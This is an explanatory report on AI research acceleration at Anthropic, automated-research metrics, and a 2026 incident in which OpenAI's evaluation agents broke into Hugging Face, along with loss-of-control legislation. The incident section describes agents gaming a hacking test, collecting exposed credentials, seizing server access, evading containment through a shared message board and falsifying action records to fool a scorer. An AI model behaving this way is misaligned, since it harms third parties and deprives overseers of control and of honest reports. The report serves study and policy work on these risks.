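METR published a longer study on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

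Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

An index of this kind is useful because no single test can track several years of progress. Early models fail almost every question on a hard test, and recent ones answer almost every question on an easy test. The index solves this by placing models and tests on one scale. In its basic form, a model with capability *C* is expected to score

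1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test with difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer program then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together.

If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A model one point above the difficulty should score 73%, one three points above should score 95%, and one four points above should score 98%. Because scores rise so little near the top, a few badly worded questions can shift the estimate of a model's capability as much as a real improvement would. This is a problem for AECI, because Anthropic's models are saturating more and more of the tests it is based on.

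METR fitted one growth rate to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after it.

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

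The confidence interval is narrower than METR's uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Most of the spread from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

An invented example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose that three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 129, so the second gain is 1.9 times the first. These scores depend on the estimated difficulty of the tests, and few models have done well enough on the hardest tests to show how much those tests differ in difficulty. If they differ less than the index assumes, the last score might be only 122, which would make the second gain 1.2 times the first. The models' order would be the same. The data are good for ranking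 models but much less good for measuring the gaps between their scores, which is what an estimate of acceleration requires.

The figure of 1.4 is also difficult to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the mixed figure a less accurate measure of Anthropic's own progress. The public evidence does not rule out the first explanation, which would weaken the case that the company's research has doubled in pace.

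A one-time jump in scores can look like a lasting change in pace. If a company usually gains 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 9, the year's total is 19, but the next year's may be 10 again. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the trend. The unreleased models make a single jump much less likely, because their scores continue the steeper trend. METR dated each model by the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

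These extra models also changed the estimate. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR's figure with the newest models was 1.9. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. People outside the company were several months behind because they had been working from released models.

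Anthropic's doubling may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check, which is a further limit of the index that no choice of method can remove. Epoch AI, which designed the original version of the index, gave the same warning about the earlier acceleration it found around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute. That leaves better algorithms and data, which resulted from some mixture of AI help, more staff and other changes. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

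METR's 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and most of the reasons for it are redacted. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the increase was due to AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

AI mostly helps people with research they direct. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". One of them told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas.

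*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of part of METR's assessment, includes METR's list of ways it could be wrong. METR may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and because AECI has sometimes lagged behind models' practical effects. It may also have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign that a lack of algorithms, data or compute would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it does not hold this conclusion firmly because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

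### Why staff report a twelvefold gain

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate than METR did. In informal Slack polls, which staff answered with emoji reactions, users of the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

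A 12-fold gain in productivity is compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress, because research also needs compute for experiments and the easiest improvements run out, as Cotra's calculation showed. There are also good reasons to doubt the 12-fold figure.

People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. METR ran a trial in 2025 (*Progress Report*, 2025) in which software developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer to finish their work. Even experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. The result is not evidence that AI still slows people down, because the tools have improved enormously since then.

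Respondents may also have compared different things. Suppose a researcher uses AI to run ten experiments in a week, and writing the code for them by hand would have taken her twelve weeks. She could honestly report a twelvefold gain. Without AI, though, she would have run only the two most promising experiments. If those two were likely to provide most of the useful results, her contribution to the next model has grown by much less than twelvefold.

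An informal poll can also mislead because the most enthusiastic users are more likely to answer, and a few very high answers can dominate the average. If nine people report a threefold gain and one reports ninetyfold, the average is about 12, though nobody gave an answer near that. Anthropic or METR could reduce this distortion by publishing the median, and the other problems by randomly assigning similar tasks to people with and without AI.

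The change from about 6 to about 12 may be more informative than either number. If staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, the exaggeration cancels out, and the newer model really is about twice as helpful. This works only if similar people answered both polls and understood the question the same way. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### The redaction dispute

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

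METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal for a question this important. It matters more who read the hidden evidence because it doesn't point clearly in one direction, and a different team might have studied the same documents and settled on 1.4 or 2.5.

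Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the day the assessment appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and had made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining what drove the speed-up might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

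His argument is strong for technical methods, since a description of a training technique that saved half the compute would help every competitor, but it is weaker for totals. If Anthropic revealed that its algorithms had improved fivefold in a year instead of threefold, competitors would learn that faster progress was possible, which they already know from METR's main conclusion, but not how to achieve it. Revealing the total could still do some harm by encouraging competitors to spend more.

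Outsiders could also check the evidence without anyone publishing it. A second group with the same access could report whether it agreed with METR. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea, arguing that legislators should see the full assessment and whatever else the company knows.

Some gaps would remain even without redactions. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models, so the test scores are Anthropic's own. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any finding. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR notes that criticising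 redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future. It published the criticism anyway, which counts in its favour, but an evaluator that depends on a company's permission will always have an incentive to hold back criticism.

### "May imminently meet", "not met" and "met"

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It described its position on the threshold in its prospectus and changed that description within days.

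| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | AI has made research much faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Private risk report | Central estimate just below 2; a higher figure is plausible |
| Early November | Amended prospectus | The company "may imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold |
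| 10 November | Further amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

The last two entries can both be true because the system card was about a single model, while the amendment was about the company's rate of progress. The policy allows Anthropic to count progress it expects as well as progress it has observed.

Suppose that a developer used to gain 10 points a year on an index, and its threshold is twice that pace, or 20 points a year. It gained 19 points in the past year, counting its newest released model, so it can correctly state that this model has not brought it to the threshold. It expects a stronger model, still in training, to score 7 points higher in three months' time. That would make 26 points in 15 months, or nearly 21 a year. The day after publishing its first statement, the developer can therefore correctly announce that it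 expects to exceed the threshold.

Including expected progress makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because safeguards can start before the stronger model exists. It also makes the result harder for outsiders to verify, because they would need the developer's forecasts, and Anthropic redacted forecasts from METR's assessment. Anthropic could have used the same rule to declare the threshold met in August, when its private estimate was just below 2 and its models were improving quickly. It might reply that it had less evidence then that the trend would last, since it had only just finished training Model 2.

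Cotra's conclusion from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold also depends on the baseline. METR compared the present pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy uses the pace it would expect without significant AI help if that is faster. METR's guess about AI's share implies that this pace is about 1.2 times the old one, so doubling it would mean reaching 2.4 times the old pace. That is above METR's central estimate of about 2, though within the range METR would not find surprising. By this stricter measure, Anthropic had probably not reached the threshold by October on observed progress alone, and would have met it only with the forecast included.

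Companies have legal reasons to disclose possible risks in a prospectus, since investors can sue over serious omissions. This may explain why Anthropic addressed the threshold there before publishing a full analysis. In his statement of 5 November, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside the company and where it stood against its policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. The determination triggers the measures described in the previous section, which do not include an automatic halt to training.

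### Other measures of automated research

In September, Anthropic had published a different kind of measure, the R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends partly on what those models classify as leading.

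The index measures how the company divides up its work, which does not translate directly into speed. If AI took over 26% of the work and gave no help with the rest, each researcher would get about 1.35 times as much done, far less than the 12 times that staff reported. Most of any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with projects that people still lead, which is how METR describes the present situation. The index could also rise because Claude takes on extra projects that nobody would otherwise have started, which would add research without reducing people's workload.

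Benjamin Todd, whose post thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of the work was. Companies normally automate the easiest tasks first, so the final tasks may take longer than the early trend suggests.

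OpenAI published its own figures in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). The most widely noticed was 3.1 agent-workdays for each day worked by a human researcher. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of research output per human day, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it measures running time. OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run, including agents started by other agents, and divides by eight. A researcher who leaves three agents working all day reaches 3.0 even if all of them fail. The figure can also understate output, because an agent may finish in minutes what would take a person a day.

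OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring useful work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the rates generally rose between January and July, but that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November OpenAI reported that success on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, with large differences between kinds of work.

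Doubling an agent's success rate can have a small or a large effect on research speed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes one hour, and if the agent fails, she has to do the whole task herself as well. At a 23% success rate, delegating takes 3.3 hours on average, longer than doing the work herself. At 46%, it takes about 2.6 hours, which saves her about 13% of her time. The agent becomes worth using here at a success rate of one in three. A company whose agents improve steadily could therefore see little benefit for a long time and then a rapid rise.

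Differences between kinds of work matter for the same reason. Agents could average 46% by succeeding at 80% of the tasks in one half and 12% in the other. People would hand over most of the first half and keep almost all of the second, and the second half would then limit overall speed.

| Measure | Figure | What it captures | Why it can differ from the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI (Anthropic) | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Gains on tasks that a program or person can grade | Harder-to-grade abilities may improve more slowly |
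| Staff polls (Anthropic) | About 12 times | How productive people feel | Experiments still need compute, and people misjudge time saved |
| R&D Automation Index (Anthropic) | 26% in August | Share of the work that AI leads | Leaves out AI's help with work that people lead |
| Agent-workdays (OpenAI) | 3.1 per human workday | Agents' running time | Counts failed and unimportant work |
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks (OpenAI) | 46% in October | Reliability on research tasks of moderate length | Says little about which tasks hold up a project |

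Only the first row measures the quantity in Anthropic's acceleration threshold, and only indirectly. The other measures could rise without progress speeding up, for example if a shortage of compute left many new ideas untested. They could also give earlier warning, because they track how a company works before the resulting models appear. OpenAI has not published an equivalent of METR's growth estimate, so its figures cannot show how close it is to the pace in its Critical level.

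## The Hugging Face attack and whether the capabilities combine

Automated research is only one precursor, and most accounts of an active loss of control involve a system that uses several together. The best test so far of whether AI systems combine these capabilities outside a staged experiment came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

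### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. According to its technical report, OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and ran the test in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the attack.

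Some of the 898 tasks appear to be impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, 93% were among these 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in an internal service meant for downloading software.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the non-profit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under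 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the attack a day later.

### What the agents wanted

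METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how OpenAI would score them. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to find clues about this scorer in records stored at Hugging Face. As METR understands it, OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

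In OpenAI's simpler account, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Some agents did search for task material in the first days, so the two accounts partly overlap. METR's account better explains why hundreds of agents joined the attack after the group had the answers. It also draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

METR's evidence has weaknesses too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they worry that it exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

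In both accounts, the agents were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. They did not set out to escape or gain power, but trying to pass a test led them to collect passwords and take over other people's servers, as instrumental convergence predicts.

### Which precursors the agents showed

The reports document coordination better than the other capabilities. One agent started the main message board and later handed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent organised hundreds of others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to this organiser. Agents also agreed on rules for shared tools, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto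 it, and went ahead when nobody answered. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The agents showed research ability in computer security, which is weaker evidence about automated AI research. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, built tools for each other and found previously unknown flaws in commercial software, but they did not try to build a better AI model. Their judgement about what to work on was also poor, since hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist.

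Neither OpenAI's chronology of the intrusion nor METR's account of the agents' main projects includes an agent copying its own weights. The agents had little need to, because OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of them. But on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access to that service. OpenAI could still end the effort by stopping its own computers, which would not be true if copies were running elsewhere. A replication test would still not detect this kind of persistence, in which a project passes from one model to another through stored files.

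There is little evidence that the agents resisted being stopped, partly because hardly anyone tried to stop them during the attack. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one of the remaining agents decided to wait for the service to recover, and another told the group that its login no longer worked. OpenAI's account of its response does not mention any agent trying to keep itself running. Several agents had volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs. This is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive, although the organisers had looked for volunteers with little left to lose.

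The agents got around containment. OpenAI shut down an earlier message board and tightened its restrictions on 5 and 6 July, but new agents were communicating again within a day of the restart on 7 July.

The agents also tried to evade oversight. METR found falsified records of the agents' actions in at least 96 of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors use records other than those transcripts.

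Self-modification appeared only in a weak form. Agents replaced part of the software that carried out their commands, and the message board served as a memory that survived environment resets, but the agents did not change their own weights. However, OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that some of it had earned rewards. Earlier agents' misbehaviour therefore helped shape later versions of the model, though no one, including the agents, had intended this.

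The incident shows that coordination, hacking and attempts to evade oversight can combine in pursuit of one goal. It does not show replication or deliberate retraining working alongside them.

### How strong the evidence is for each component

Uuk and colleagues identified eight properties that published accounts treat as necessary for a power-seeking AI to escape control, and graded the evidence for each one separately. The eight do not include automated research or self-modification, and the assessment also leaves out passive loss of control. It does not cover the Hugging Face attack, because they stopped searching for studies in August 2025.

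Three of the researchers independently rated each study's measurement, scope and realism as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative evidence. Otherwise, a study rated mostly "proceed with caution" counted as weak evidence, and one rated mostly "reasonable" counted as strong evidence. The grade for each property then depended on whether its studies were evidence for or against it.

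| Property | Studies | Grade | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Skill at coding may not carry over to dangerous work |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | The two studies disagree |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may be random rather than aimed at a wrong goal |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Controlled settings with cooperative participants |
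| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Artificial training or leading prompts |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Staged crises that left the model few other options |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Models may have memorised the tests |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Most experiments steer the model towards deceiving |

Most properties are rated "weakly plausible" because the experiments are artificial, not because models failed them. Only one study earned a strong grade, and it found that models lacked situational awareness. If the raters were stricter, every "weakly plausible" property except strategic deception would fall to "speculative". If they were more lenient, agency and strategic deception would rise to "highly plausible", and situational awareness would move from "weakly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

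The July attack would probably change some of these grades. The agents broke into a real company and nobody staged the break-in, so the incident is better evidence of reward hacking outside the laboratory than either of the two studies. It also bears on situational awareness, because the agents worked out that many others were running in parallel and planned around how they expected OpenAI to grade them, though their expectations were wrong. It adds much less to the evidence on replication and self-preservation.

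Uuk and colleagues do not combine the eight grades into an estimate for loss of control. In the threat models, the properties are necessary, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient together, and no validated model describes how they interact. For example, an AI model may have to recognise that it is being tested before it can deliberately underperform, so evidence about one ability affects how likely the other is. The Singapore Consensus likewise treats current experiments as evidence about components rather than about a full loss of control.

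### Whether a contained incident is reassuring

The attack suggests but doesn't establish that lasting loss of control is a remote danger. Hundreds of capable agents broke into a company, but they lost their access within days. They never found a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In its preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and instructions that its coding customers get could cut their tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its earlier level.

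How reassuring this is depends on why the attack ended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and many agents had already stopped for an unknown reason. The agents were not trying to keep control of anything that no longer helped their scores. A group with a longer-term goal might have used the same skills to hide from people.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the shared service, which prompted a fuller investigation, but the leaders responsible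 for incident response still did not grasp how important the messages were. OpenAI later began shutting down the research model and its relatives, but on 29 July it found another version running.

Whether the attack counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Developers could not reliably predict or steer these agents, so the attack meets the definition Uuk and colleagues use. It does not meet the one in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

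A single contained incident is also weak evidence of how often such incidents would end badly. Suppose one person thinks incidents like this have a 1% chance of leading to a lasting loss of control, and another thinks the chance is 20%. Both expected a good outcome, so an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should raise her confidence in the first person only from 50% to about 55% after seeing one. Ten similar incidents that all ended well would raise it to about 89%, provided the models had not become more capable in the meantime.

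### Whether partial evidence adds up

Having some evidence for every component does not make the whole scenario likely. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen depends on how the steps are related.

| How the five steps are related | Chance that all five happen |
|---|---|
| Some steps rule out others | 0% |
| Each step is independent of the rest | About 3% |
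| All the steps depend partly on the system's general ability | About 30% |
| The steps stand or fall together | 50% |

The 3% is 0.5 to the fifth power. In the third row, half of all future systems are strong and complete each step 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and complete each step 10% of the time. The average for any one step is still 50%, but a strong system completes all five about 59% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the overall chance is about 30%. The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because many of the relevant skills improve together as models become more capable. In the Fudan experiments, for instance, models with higher general ability replicated more often.

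The Hugging Face attack suggests another reason why the steps may be linked. When agents share what they find, no single agent has to complete every step. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of completing each step. An agent working alone would complete all five about once in ten billion attempts. If 1,200 agents tried independently and shared every success, then for each step, at least one of them would almost certainly succeed. Real agents would do worse because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, as the shared belief in a nonexistent check showed.

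Some steps can also interfere with each other. Large-scale coordination makes hiding harder. In early July, for example, the agents' traffic overloaded the service they depended on and brought in OpenAI's security staff. A system that limited its traffic enough to avoid this would lose some of the benefits of working in a large group.

This kind of calculation will give too high a probability if it omits a difficult step, such as surviving a long search by skilled defenders, and too low a probability if there are other routes to the same outcome. Three independent routes with a 3% chance each would give about 9% in total. The grades from Uuk and colleagues cannot be used for the missing numbers because they are not probabilities.

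Testing combinations directly would give better evidence. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Researchers could study this by running a similar group of agents on a closed network while a team tried to shut them down. They could vary whether the agents can communicate and whether their tasks are solvable, and see which changes make the group harder to stop. They would need a different model, because OpenAI has encrypted the one behind most of the attack and withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

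## Laws that name loss of control or self-improvement

Company thresholds are mostly voluntary, but legislators have begun to write some of the same capabilities into law. An EU code and statutes in California and New York cover loss of control. Bills in Congress and proposals in California would add rules on self-improvement. The definitions in these measures determine whether a developer must disclose a precursor capability when it appears.

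### The EU's Code of Practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chairs of the drafting groups call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act (statement in *AI Act Documents*, EU Artificial Intelligence Act website). A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. Those duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

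Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model). The chapter lists possible causes of loss of control, including self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The list includes all four of the most-discussed precursors in some form.

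The chapter also lists propensities for companies to consider, such as misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals, and "colluding" with other AI systems. Another list covers a model's circumstances, such as its access to tools and computing power, and how closely people oversee it. The Code therefore covers capability, propensity and opportunity, while most company thresholds cover only capability.

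A signatory must write a framework that defines tiers of risk and the safeguards for each. It must estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It runs quick tests throughout development and a full assessment before release. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them.

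Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The company sends the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model. Signatories must report serious incidents. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they have two days to report if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach.

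### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or an act such as assault or theft, or "evading the control of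 its frontier developer or user".

A critical safety incident, by contrast, has already happened. Loss of control, which the statute doesn't define, counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

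Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Violations of the statute carry civil penalties.

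SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use, and to comply with it. If a developer included a threshold for automated research and then crossed it, the law would require the safeguards the developer had promised. But the developer sets the threshold and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

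New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). After amendments in early 2026, its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53 and includes a model that evades its developer's control. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California does, and has a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The AI law think tank LawAI compares a federal draft's transparency and incident-reporting rules to those of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

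### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely various AI incidents are, including loss of control. Its definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote, lists seven kinds of behaviour, including pursuing goals different from those the system's operators intended, subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms", and behaving "contrary to its instruction or programming". Only the last of the seven, unpredictable behaviour, has to be harmful to count.

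The definition covers shutdown resistance before anyone gets hurt, unlike SB 53's incident rules. But it also covers a coding agent that edits a file after a user tells it not to. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends different legal obligations for minor deviations, serious but containable events, and permanent catastrophes. Otherwise, governments may overreact to small failures and prepare too little for large ones. The bill appears not to have become law.

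The FRONTIER Act is a broader bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license independent auditors. The July summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), counts loss of control as a critical safety incident without mentioning death or injury.

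Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement and expand incident reporting. The new version would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the July bill would have barred states from adding obligations in the areas it covers. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. The new rules could be broad or narrow, depending on how that text defines self-improvement.

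The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal body track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

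Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not cover such an attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. The attack began in an evaluation and involved an unreleased model. SB 53 might cover it, since the agents falsified records during a test of hacking skill rather than deception, but somebody would have to decide whether the falsification showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

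All these federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### California's November proposals

On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under them the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

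Under a California proposal, officials could order an AI model shut down only if its developer could not or would not contain the danger, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

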